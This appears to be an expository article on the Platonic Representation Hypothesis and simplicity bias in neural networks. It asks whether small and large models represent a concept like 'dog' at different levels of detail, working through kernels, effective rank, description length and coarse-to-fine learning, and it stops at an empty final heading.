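# Simplicity bias in neural representations: do small and large models encode a concept such as "dog" at different levels of detail?

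## What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis says about model size and the concept of a dog

Today's language and image models are artificial neural networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that such networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, even when they differ in design and learn from different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the objects outside only by the shadows those objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and larger networks recover more of the world that casts them.

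Part of the proposed explanation is simplicity bias, a network's tendency to settle on a simple solution among those that fit the data. In discussing this bias, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" says that a network with a million parameters might represent a dog quite differently from one with a billion, but it does not specify the difference. The larger network might encode finer distinctions within the concept, such as those between breeds, or it might encode a simpler version of the concept that other large networks share.

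### Representations and kernels

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Model size is the number of parameters. Training sets their values by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A photograph of a border collie enters a neural network as a grid of pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list at a chosen layer is the network's representation of the photograph. Formally, a representation is a function f that assigns to every input x a vector f(x) of n numbers, where n is the width of the layer.

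The individual numbers are of little use for comparing two networks. The fortieth number in one has no counterpart in the other, and the lists may not even be equally long. What does carry over is which inputs a network places close together. Huh and colleagues therefore describe a representation by its kernel, the table of similarities that it gives for every pair of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

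The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For vectors of a fixed length the sum is largest when they point the same way. To borrow an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), a language model's vector for "dog" lies relatively close to its vectors for "pet" and "furry" and farther from "molasses". Two representations count as the same if their kernels match, and representational alignment is the degree to which they do. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.)

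An invented case shows how a kernel registers detail. Suppose two networks receive the same pictures and give these similarities, where 1 means identical:

| Pair of pictures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Two border collies | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Border collie and bulldog | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Border collie and cat | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both networks separate dogs from cats to the same extent, so they agree on coarse structure, the arrangement of whole categories relative to one another. Only network B separates the breeds well, so it represents dogs in more detail, and the networks differ in fine structure, the arrangement of members within a category. A comparison that mostly measured the separation between dogs and cats would rate the two networks as nearly identical.

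### The hypothesis and its three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues write that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their ...". In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had described a similar idea, that all networks that perform well might represent the world in the same way. They called it the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh and colleagues add that the common representation reflects the world behind the data. They support this with a survey of earlier work and with their own comparisons, in which stronger models had more similar representations. Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the community finds the idea obvious and the other half "obviously wrong". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what object the representations would be converging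 to.

The proposed causes correspond to parts of the standard recipe for training:

f* = argmin over f in F of { average of L(f, x) over the dataset + R(f) }

F is the set of functions a given network can reach by changing its parameters. L measures the error on one example x, and R is an optional penalty that discourages certain solutions. Training searches for the function in F with the lowest total of error and penalty.

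Task generality concerns the data and the loss L. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" states that there are "fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for some smaller number of tasks. Many representations work for telling dogs from cats. Fewer work if the network must also name breeds and write captions, and those must keep breeds apart somewhere. Task generality therefore pushes toward detail as well as agreement, although the paper states only the effect on agreement.

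The Platonic Representation Hypothesis states, "Bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation than smaller models," because a model's capacity limits the set of functions it can represent. The argument assumes that an optimal representation exists. Two small networks of different design may both be unable to represent it, so each learns a different approximation. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the optimum, and with enough data and good optimisation they converge on it.

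Simplicity bias concerns the regularization term, R, and any tendencies training has without an explicit penalty. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" claims that deep networks are "biased toward finding simple fits to the data", and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias".

A larger function class F may include the best solution, but it also includes many more ways to fit the same training data. Two large networks could in principle learn very different fits, so size alone might make networks less alike. Simplicity bias counters this if it leads large networks to the simplest fit available. Convergence therefore depends on simplicity bias narrowing the options more than size widens them. In his doctoral thesis, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) acknowledges that the forces behind convergence often appear to be in tension, and adds the condition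 that the data must grow even faster than what a model can express.

Infinitely many networks can compute the same function with different kernels, and this is the problem that simplicity bias has to solve. In a two-layer linear network, the first layer computes W₁x and the second multiplies the result by W₂. For any invertible matrix T, replacing W₁ with T⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂T leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. However, the hidden representation becomes T⁻¹W₁x, and unless T is a rotation, its kernel generally changes too.

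Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use this construction in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* to show that most of the perfect solutions in such linear networks do not match one another. They then prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, nevertheless favours solutions that do. This method updates the parameters from small random batches of data, and they model the effect of the randomness as a small extra penalty on large gradients. Under that penalty, every hidden layer of every network ends up with the same representation, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth and are trained on differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

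In the proof, this convergence comes from none of the three causes above. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so none has the advantage of computing a simpler one. The network must be at least as wide as the rank of the target mapping, which is the number of independent directions in it, but extra width does not change the endpoint. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, breaks the perfect match in this model, whereas Huh and colleagues list it among the possible sources of a helpful simplicity bias. The proof covers linear networks under restrictive assumptions about noise, so it does not refute the simplicity explanation for real networks. It does show that networks can converge without a simplicity bias, and that a preference for one kind of simplicity can make representations diverge.

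### What the remark about the dog claims

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis opens its discussion of simplicity bias by observing that two models can agree on the training data and still develop distinct internal representations. The paper calls it "not unreasonable to posit" that the representations "used to detect a dog" in a model with one million parameters could be "quite different" from those in a model with one billion. It then asks what would stop the billion-parameter model from learning an "overly complicated and distinct representation", and offers simplicity bias as one possible answer.

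So the remark is a hedged supposition that motivates the next step of an argument, and it leaves open whether the small network encodes less detail. "Quite different" covers several cases. The small network might be coarser, with all breeds in nearly the same spot. It might draw as many distinctions but arrange them differently, for instance with dogs closer to cats than to wolves. It might also rely on something incidental, such as grass in the background. The task in the example doesn't require detail either, since a network can detect dogs well without distinguishing a bulldog from a border collie.

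If anything, the passage suggests a concern that the large model will be too complicated, which is different from being too detailed. A network could store many special cases for recognising dogs and still have no consistent place for each breed. Another could arrange two hundred breeds along a few regular dimensions, such as size and coat length.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports no experiment on the dog example, and its section on simplicity bias contains no new experiments. The smallest language model that Huh plots in the thesis version of the comparison has 560 million parameters, far more than the small network in the remark would have. The section on simplicity bias relies on earlier publications, from Solomonoff's 1964 work on induction to several studies of neural networks. In one of these studies, which is also a chapter of the thesis, Huh and other colleagues varied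 depth, the number of layers, and found that deeper networks produce kernels with fewer effective directions of variation. Huh states there that the finding concerns the simplicity of the representations and makes no claim about the simplicity of the function. This gives some support for a link between depth and one kind of simplicity. "The bigger the model, the stronger the bias" is a broader claim, because a model can also grow by becoming wider and because simplicity has other meanings.

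Huh and colleagues' later discussion of limitations better supports the reading in terms of level of detail. They note that different kinds of input can carry different information. For example, their project page points out that a picture of an apple shows whether it is red or green, which the word "apple" does not reveal. They therefore sketch a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which models converge to the same representation if their inputs are informative enough and their capacity is high enough. Otherwise, the poorer representation will match the richer one only up to a cap set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of each model. Huh and colleagues call this a starting point and add that the cap "might or might not be practically important".

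"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports a preliminary test of its claim about information. It used a language model to summarise long, dense image descriptions at several lengths, then compared the representations of the resulting captions with those of the images. Longer captions gave better agreement. The paper reports no comparable test of its claim about capacity. In its other measurements, stronger language models agreed more with vision models, which fits a cap set by capacity but fits task generality and simplicity bias equally well.

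Even if capacity does limit agreement between models, this does not show that small models represent concepts coarsely. Limited capacity restricts how much of a richer representation a small model can match, but does not determine which part. A small network might keep the broad categories and lose the breeds, or it might keep fine distinctions among the dogs that are common in its training data and represent rare animals badly.

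### The idealised argument and its detailed endpoint

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an endpoint of convergence that they describe as one candidate among several. They model the world as a sequence of discrete events, such as the appearance of a border collie or a sheep. An observation turns each event into a picture, a word or some other signal. The crucial assumption is that observations are one-to-one, meaning that every event has exactly one picture and one text, and no two events share either.

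The network in the argument is a contrastive learner, which learns by telling apart two kinds of pairs. Positive pairs are observations that occurred close together in time, and negative pairs are observations drawn independently. The network scores how likely a pair is to be positive by taking the inner product of the vectors that represent the two observations. SimCLR, a method for images, and SimCSE, a method for sentences, have objectives of this general type.

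The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. For observations a and b these odds depend on how often the two occur together, P(a, b), compared with how often they would do so by chance, P(a)P(b). The logarithm of that ratio is called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If border collies and sheep each make up one in a hundred observations, one pair in ten thousand would combine them in a given order by chance. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the ratio of the true rate to the chance rate is 10, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 2.3. If bulldogs and sheep appear together only at the chance rate, their PMI is zero.

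The proportion of positive to negative pairs in training adds a constant to the best score, so a network that reaches the optimum satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + constant

The left side is the kernel, so in this world the similarity of two observations equals their PMI up to a constant. Because observation is assumed to be one-to-one, every event has its own picture and its own word, and the pictures of a collie and a sheep occur together exactly as often as the words for them. Both kinds of data therefore yield the same PMI table, and a vision network and a language network that fit their data perfectly end with the same kernel, apart from the constant.

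This endpoint is detailed. If a network gave border collies and bulldogs the same vector, the two breeds would be equally similar to everything else, including sheep. That can match the PMI table only if both breeds co-occur with everything else in the same proportions. If they don't, the optimal representation must separate them. The table holds every pairwise co-occurrence statistic, for breeds as well as broad categories, and lacks only patterns that involve three or more events. Models that converged to it would therefore agree on fine distinctions as well as broad ones.

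A detailed endpoint can still be simple in one sense, because a short rule can generate many distinctions. Huh and colleagues suggest that the representation might be relatively simple if, as some physicists hold, the fundamental laws of nature are simple. Having few directions of variation is a different kind of simplicity, and it does restrict detail. A layer of n numbers can produce a kernel with at most n independent directions. A full PMI table for a large number of events may need far more, in which case a narrow network would have to approximate it. Huh and colleagues do not use this consequence of linear algebra in their derivation, but it is one definite way size could limit detail.

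"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. It proves that a smoothness condition, which it calls "somewhat strict", is sufficient for vectors to reproduce the PMI table exactly. Among other things, the condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance, so it excludes even the collies and sheep above. The paper says the condition can probably be relaxed, since convergence does not need an exact fit. The requirement of one-to-one observation matters more for the concept of a dog. Thousands of photographs fit the caption "a dog", and a language model that reads only this caption has no information about the breed. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the captioned Wikipedia pictures in its experiment contained very similar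 information in image and text by design, whereas most data have features that resist translation.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the PMI rule on real colour data. It counts how often pairs of pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, computes the PMI and uses it to arrange the colours in space. It also arranges colours using the similarities that two language models assign to sentences about 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly reproduce a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. Since the colours are members of a single category, this is a small piece of evidence about fine structure. But colour is a favourable case because it has few dimensions and a well-known geometry, and a result for 20 common words may not extend to dog breeds.

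### Two expectations about larger models

Capacity and simplicity bias together imply that, given the same training data, a billion-parameter network should learn a simpler solution than a million-parameter network. Two networks of a billion parameters each should also have more similar kernels than two small ones.

The other expectation is that larger models have richer representations, so a large network should separate dog breeds that a small one merges. Task generality, the cap set by capacity and the PMI endpoint all support this expectation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a related argument. Language models keep improving as developers add capacity together with data and computing power, which suggests that the extra capacity goes into useful computation. On the same account, however, the share of a layer's dimensions that a network uses probably tracks its performance on new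 data more closely than it tracks its parameter count, so a larger model that performs no better need not have richer representations.

The two expectations are compatible if simplicity means a short underlying rule, but they are in tension if it means few directions of variation. Measurements could also support one expectation without the other. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, find that image and text models share coarse structure, but they find no evidence of fine-grained agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace part of such disputes to the different criteria that researchers use for alignment. Two large networks might each distinguish far more breeds than any small network but arrange them differently, in which case their representations would be more detailed without being more alike at the level of breeds.

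## Theory: what counts as simple, and when the simplest fit is detailed

A preference for simple solutions may or may not keep a large model from encoding the difference between a border collie and a bulldog, depending on what "simple" means. Researchers use the word for at least three things: a short description of the network's function, a small number of dimensions in its representation, and reliance on whatever cue is easiest to extract from the input. A network can be simple in one sense and complicated in another.

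### Three senses of simplicity

Algorithmic information theory measures the simplicity of a string of bits x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones is simple because a loop of a few lines can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. The measure also applies to functions, because a function's outputs for every input, listed in a fixed order, form a string.

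No algorithm can compute K exactly, so researchers use the string's compressed length instead. K also depends on the programming language. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), changing the language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. That constant is negligible for very long strings, but it can change which of two functions counts as simpler when their descriptions differ in length by only a few thousand bits.

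For the number of dimensions in a representation, the usual measure is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in *The Effective Rank* (2007). A matrix such as a kernel has a list of singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of its variation along each independent direction. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares pₖ that add up to 1, and

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ )

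The result is 1 if a single direction carries everything. If several directions carry equal shares, it is simply their number.

Suppose that one direction separates dogs from cats and carries 90 per cent of the total, while ten others separate breeds and carry 1 per cent each. The ordinary rank is 11, but the effective rank is about 1.7. A network with no breed directions would have an effective rank of 1. A network can therefore have a low effective rank and still encode a full set of breed distinctions, provided they are faint.

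*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that deeper networks have kernels of lower effective rank. The networks compared had all reached zero training error, so a worse fit can't explain the difference. In one task, networks of four or eight layers did better on new data than shallower or deeper ones, so the lowest rank was not the best.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified model of a deep classifier and traces a similar effect to how low-rank matrices preserve the size of a signal through a long chain of multiplications. With ten classes, the effective rank of the outputs fell as the number of layers rose, and one ten-layer run ended at rank 2. Even such a severe loss of dimensions need not merge categories, because two dimensions can still separate ten classes, for instance as ten points around a circle, although the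 gaps between neighbours are smaller.

A network can be simple in the sense that it relies on easily extracted cues. Swans differ from bears in colour, shape and usual background, and any one of these may be enough to sort a given set of photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias as dependence on a few directions of the input when the other directions would also suffice. The paper's test combines one image's component along those few directions with the remainder of a second image. If the output stays the same as for the first image, and a separate network can learn the task from the remainders alone, the original network has ignored usable information.

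Morwani and colleagues also prove a strong version of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. If a single threshold on one input coordinate separates the classes, the trained network relies on that coordinate alone, no matter how many other coordinates could separate them with a more complicated boundary. The proof assumes unlimited width, so at least in this setting, even an enormous network doesn't use all the coordinates that could separate the classes.

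*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* describes using a low-capacity network to detect shortcut cues, on the reasoning that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on something superficial. A small dog detector that relied on grass in the background would therefore differ from a large one in its choice of cue rather than in level of detail.

### Why random networks already favour simple functions

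Part of the bias towards short descriptions exists before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared.

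If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly never contain the same one twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again, and all the frequent ones were highly compressible. The frequencies fit a curve on which the commonest function turns up about once in 90 settings and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. This agrees with a general bound,

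P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that a random setting produces the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

The reason is redundancy, as Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues show in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). Consider a network with ten inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and one output, where each weight is drawn uniformly from Q values, including zero. If a function needs only two hidden units, the network computes it whenever two of its units have the right weights and the other 98 have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 98 units can then be anything, because they don't affect the output, so only 120 weights have to be right, 20 incoming and 100 outgoing. For a function that needs 20 hidden units, 300 weights have to be right. The probability of computing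 the function is therefore at least Q⁻¹²⁰ for the simple one and at least Q⁻³⁰⁰ for the complex one.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that larger models have a stronger bias. Widening the network to 200 hidden units raises the two counts to 220 and 400. The lower limits on both functions' probabilities fall, but their ratio remains Q¹⁸⁰. In plain networks with more hidden layers, the corresponding bound contains products of the two widths, so the gap grows as the network widens. It stops growing if each unit has its own scaling factor, which is common in practical designs. These are only lower limits, so they don't settle how the true bias changes with width.

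Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, since the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) find that random networks with moderate initial weights give each function a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels this growth. When they made the spread of the initial weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions were collectively more likely because there are so many of them.

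They then trained both kinds of network until they reproduced 64 of the 128 outputs without error. Networks with the stronger bias typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those with the weaker bias typically learned more complex ones. Combining the probabilities from random networks with the constraints of the data predicted these outcomes well. So in this small system, training largely preserved a bias the networks already had.

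"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" cites the 2018 experiment for its claim that deep networks favour simple fits. The experiment supports that claim, but not the paper's further claim that the bias is stronger in larger models. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express all the functions being compared, adding parameters should change their probabilities very little. Mingard and colleagues got similar results from small networks and from calculations for infinitely wide ones. They call network size "not an important factor" for the broad question of why networks generalise at all, but say width may matter for finer differences in performance.

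Depth has more effect, and the direction depends on how simplicity is defined. In the image experiments of Mingard and colleagues, extra layers pushed networks with large initial weights further into the regime where the preference for simple functions is weak. In the experiments of Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, extra layers lowered the effective rank, which is a different kind of simplicity. The set-ups differ, but even within one set-up there is no reason to expect the two kinds of simplicity to change together.

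### When detail pays for itself

Networks learn dog breeds as well as the broader concept "dog", despite their bias towards simple functions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains why by treating learning as compression. It follows the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data.

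Imagine sending a colleague the labels for N pictures that the colleague already has. One way is to send a model first and then, for each picture, whatever the model fails to predict. A label y to which the model p gives probability p(y | x) costs −log₂ p(y | x) bits. A label with probability one half costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. If L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself, the whole message has length

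L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

with the sum taken over all N examples. Its expected length is

L(p) + N × [ H + D(p) ]

Here H is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the imperfect model p costs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's). H is the same for every candidate, so it has no influence on the choice. The best model minimises

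L(p) + N × D(p)

The cost of describing the model is paid once, while the cost of its errors is paid for every example.

In an invented example, a "dog only" model takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.05 bits per example, while a "dog with breeds" model takes 5,000 bits and has a loss of 0.01 bits per example.

| Training examples | "Dog only" | "Dog with breeds" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,500 bits | 5,100 bits |
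| 100,000 | 6,000 bits | 6,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 51,000 bits | 15,000 bits |

The detailed model takes 4,000 more bits to describe but uses 0.04 fewer bits per example, so its total description is shorter once N exceeds 4,000 / 0.04 = 100,000. The preference for short descriptions is the same in every row of the table, but it selects the detailed model only when there is enough data.

Extra detail shortens the total description only if it improves predictions on the task. If the labels say only "dog" or "not dog" and knowing the breed doesn't help predict them, both models have the same loss per example, and the detailed one remains 4,000 bits longer overall. The saving also depends on how often the detail is used. Suppose that recognising one particular breed adds 200 bits to the model and saves 1 bit on every picture of that breed. The saving then equals the added bits after 200 such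 pictures. That takes 200,000 training examples if the breed makes up one picture in a thousand, and 20 million if it makes up one in a hundred thousand. On this account, a network should learn to distinguish common breeds well before rare ones.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was 5 or higher. Each picture had up to three cues: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels.

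In one version, shape completely determined the answer, and colour indicated the correct answer in three quarters of the pictures. Colour is much easier to learn, but a model that uses only colour loses about 0.8 bits per example. The theory therefore predicts that networks will rely on colour when they have few examples and on shape when they have more.

In another version the experimenters flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, so shape could give at most 85 per cent accuracy. Colour was useless by itself, because red meant "5 or higher" in half the pictures and "below 5" in the other half. The watermark showed which of these two rules applied, but using it meant memorising up to a hundred arbitrary patterns. Networks were predicted to use shape at moderate amounts of data and switch to the watermarks with more data.

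The description length L(p) of a real network is hard to measure directly, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from the speed of learning. They trained networks on increasing numbers of examples in which only one cue was informative. They measured how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the final network did, and added up the differences. A cue that a network learns from a few examples produces a small total and counts as simple. They used these totals to calculate how much data it should take for the preferred cue to change, then trained networks on the full task and recorded when it changed. They measured reliance on a cue by how far accuracy fell when they shuffled that cue between pictures.

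The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Networks abandoned a cue earlier when it was less reliable, and adopted watermarks later when the set of watermarks was larger. The theory predicts an abrupt change, but real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of cues near the switching point.

This is good evidence that the trade-off governs which cue a network uses, but the prediction is less independent than the correlation suggests. "Simple" here means "quickly learned by this kind of network", so the prediction for combined cues came from networks' behaviour on each cue separately, not from a measure of simplicity fixed in advance. The tasks were also small, and the authors expect richer behaviour where many partly informative cues interact.

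Two points are relevant to the concept of a dog. First, shape could be captured at different levels of detail. The candidates ranged from models that captured a few crude geometric features to ones that captured the subtleties of handwriting, so more data should favour finer detail within a cue as well as a change of cue. Second, the watermarks are details that improve predictions on the training distribution but fail elsewhere, so a network that encodes more detail hasn't necessarily learned more about the digits.

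### Equal fit and best fit

The two expectations about large models, that they should be simpler and that they should be richer, concern different comparisons. Simplicity bias selects the simplest adequate fit, and what counts as adequate depends on the data and on what the network can achieve.

In the invented dog example, suppose a small and a large network are trained on the same million pictures. The small network cannot represent the breeds, and its few layers force it to build "dog only" from a patchwork of cases that takes 1,400 bits to describe. The large network can express the same function with the 1,000-bit rule, so it is simpler at equal fit, when both lose 0.05 bits per example. If each then continues to its own best fit, the small network stays where it is, with a total of 51,400 bits for its description and its loss over all the pictures. The large network learns the breeds,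 which lowers its total to 15,000 bits but gives it a longer description and finer distinctions than the small one. The same simplicity bias therefore makes the larger network simpler at equal fit and more detailed at best fit.

An experiment by Mingard and colleagues separates the two effects of capacity. They excluded every function above a chosen complexity, so the network could learn only from the remaining set. When the limit was below the complexity of the target, the network typically could not fit the training data. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity changed little for strongly biased networks, which still learned simple functions. Extra capacity therefore made the learned functions more complex only as far as the task required. Because the experiment limited complexity directly rather than the number of parameters, it illustrates the logic but does not measure the effect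 of model size.

Researchers often measure a network's simplicity by how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point out that a small change in output can mean either that the network is biased toward simple functions or that it is too weak to express more complex ones. They propose using the ratio of its sensitivity to broad, gradual patterns in an image to its sensitivity to fine texture. When they smoothed the response of the units in one image network to strengthen its simplicity bias, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. Similarly, a small dog detector that fails to separate breeds may be biased toward a coarse representation or unable to form a more detailed one.

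### From the amount of data to the size of the model

The formula L(p) + N × D(p) contains the number of training examples but not the number of parameters. Marty and colleagues varied only the data, and all their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Their result is evidence that more data leads to more complex solutions, but predicting the effect of model size requires further assumptions.

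The capacity argument of Huh and colleagues gives one reason why small and large networks might differ. A small network cannot learn a breed model that it cannot express, however much data it is trained on. This limit separates small networks from large ones only when the small ones are too small for the task, and a million parameters may be ample for a few dozen breeds.

The description length of a solution, L(p), may also change with network size. Marty and colleagues note that L(p) depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built into it. Pretraining, for example, should shorten the description of complex solutions by supplying part of their structure. Suppose a larger network learns breeds from fewer examples, so that the detailed model takes 3,000 bits to describe instead of 5,000, while "dog only" still takes 1,000. The crossover then falls from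 100,000 examples to 50,000. With between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, the large network would represent breeds and the small one would not, even if both were able to. But the crossover moves only if the difference between the two description lengths changes, so extra parameters that shorten both by the same amount would leave it where it was. Experiments would have to show whether size changes the difference, and the theory of random networks gives little reason to assume that it does.

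Developers usually train larger models on more data, and more data alone should favour finer distinctions. If a large published model encodes more detail than a small one, we can't attribute the difference to the number of parameters unless both models learned from the same examples.

Finzi and colleagues link resources to detail more directly. They consider the shortest two-part description of the data that an observer can use within a fixed computation budget, and define the structure available to that observer, which they call epiplexity, as the length of the model part. The same data can then look random to one observer and structured to another. Differences between two similar breeds might be noise for a network that can do little computation per picture, but a usable pattern for one that can do more.

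But more computation doesn't always lead to a longer model. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, which produce stable and moving shapes. An observer with unlimited computation can predict the grid by applying the rules, and needs no catalogue of shapes. An observer with limited computation predicts better by learning the kinds of shape and how they interact, which takes a longer model. By analogy, a larger network might replace a mid-sized network's list of breeds with a compact rule that generates them, and so have a shorter description without merging any breeds.

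## Theory: why coarse distinctions are learned before fine ones

The description-length argument explains which distinctions are worth encoding, but not the order in which a network learns them, or which ones it fails to learn when it is too small to learn them all. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order for a network simple enough to solve exactly. They wanted to explain why children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals against plants, before finer ones.

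Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It is a deep linear network with two layers, the kind Ziyin and Chuang used to show that networks can compute the same function with different kernels. A single layer could compute the same functions, but using two layers changes how the network learns them.

### The strength of a distinction

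The training data amount to a table of items and properties. In this invented example, 1 means the animal has the property, −1 means it doesn't, and 0 means the property doesn't apply.

| Item | Eight properties that separate dogs from cats | One property that separates spaniels from terriers |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 for each | 1 |
| Terrier | 1 for each | −1 |
| Siamese cat | −1 for each | 0 |
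| Persian cat | −1 for each | 0 |

Singular value decomposition splits any such table into modes. Each mode combines a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties and a singular value s, which measures the mode's strength. This table has two modes. The first separates dogs from cats, and the second separates spaniels from terriers. In a table this regular, a mode's strength is the square root of the number of items times the number of properties it involves. The strength is √(4 × 8), or about 5.7, for the first mode and √(2 × 1), or about 1.4, for the second. In suitable units, these are 4 and 1. The broad distinction is stronger because it involves more animals and more properties.

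### The learning curve of each mode

If the network starts from small random weights and training reduces the squared error, each mode grows independently of the others. Let a be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode whose true strength is s. The two layers each contribute a factor of √a. Training changes each layer's factor in proportion to the other layer's factor and to the remaining gap, s − a. Together these changes give

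da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a)

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀ )

This is an S-shaped curve. While a is tiny, it grows like money at compound interest, and the interest rate is proportional to s. A mode of strength 4 therefore compounds four times as fast as a mode of strength 1. Saxe and colleagues show that the time a mode takes to grow from a small starting value ε to within ε of its full strength is

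t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01, the network takes about 1.5τ to learn to tell dogs from cats and 4.6τ, roughly three times as long, to learn to tell spaniels from terriers. The ratio approaches four as the initial weights shrink.

| Training time | Dog against cat, share learned | Spaniel against terrier, share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% |
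| 4.6τ | 100% | 99% |

The hidden representation follows the same schedule. Its kernel is the sum of the modes learned so far, each weighted by its current strength:

K(i, j) = Σ a × v(i) × v(j)

where v(i) is the position of item i in a mode's pattern over the items. On a scale where identical representations score 1, the similarity of the spaniel and the terrier is 0.92 at time τ and 0.33 at the end of training. A network stopped at time τ would have nearly merged the breeds, even though its training data distinguish them.

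Learning in stages also causes temporary errors. In one of the paper's examples, the network learns the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish. Until it learns the mode that separates birds from fish, it predicts to some degree that salmon fly, because canaries do. A network with a single layer never makes such errors. Its modes all approach their final strength at the same rate, whether they are strong or weak, so it learns coarse and fine distinctions at about the same time.

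Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data. Pairs that started from small random weights ended with nearly identical kernels, although their individual units differed. Pairs that started from large weights learned the same input–output function but had different kernels.

### When the fine distinction is the stronger one

In the theory, a network learns stronger distinctions first, and whether the strongest are also the broadest depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues analysed data from a simple model of evolution, in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch. In such data, broader distinctions have larger singular values. They also constructed data in which lower-level categories tend to have opposite properties, and there the finer distinctions were stronger. In the table above, if spaniels and terriers differed in 20 properties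 instead of one, the distinction between breeds would have a strength of √40, or about 6.3, and the network would learn it before the distinction between dogs and cats.

How often a class appears in the training data also affects when a network learns it. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a model on two common classes and two rare ones. The model began to separate the common classes by step 13 but still confused the rare ones with each other after step 30. A network might therefore learn to tell two common breeds apart before it learns a broad category that seldom appears in its data.

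### From training time to network size

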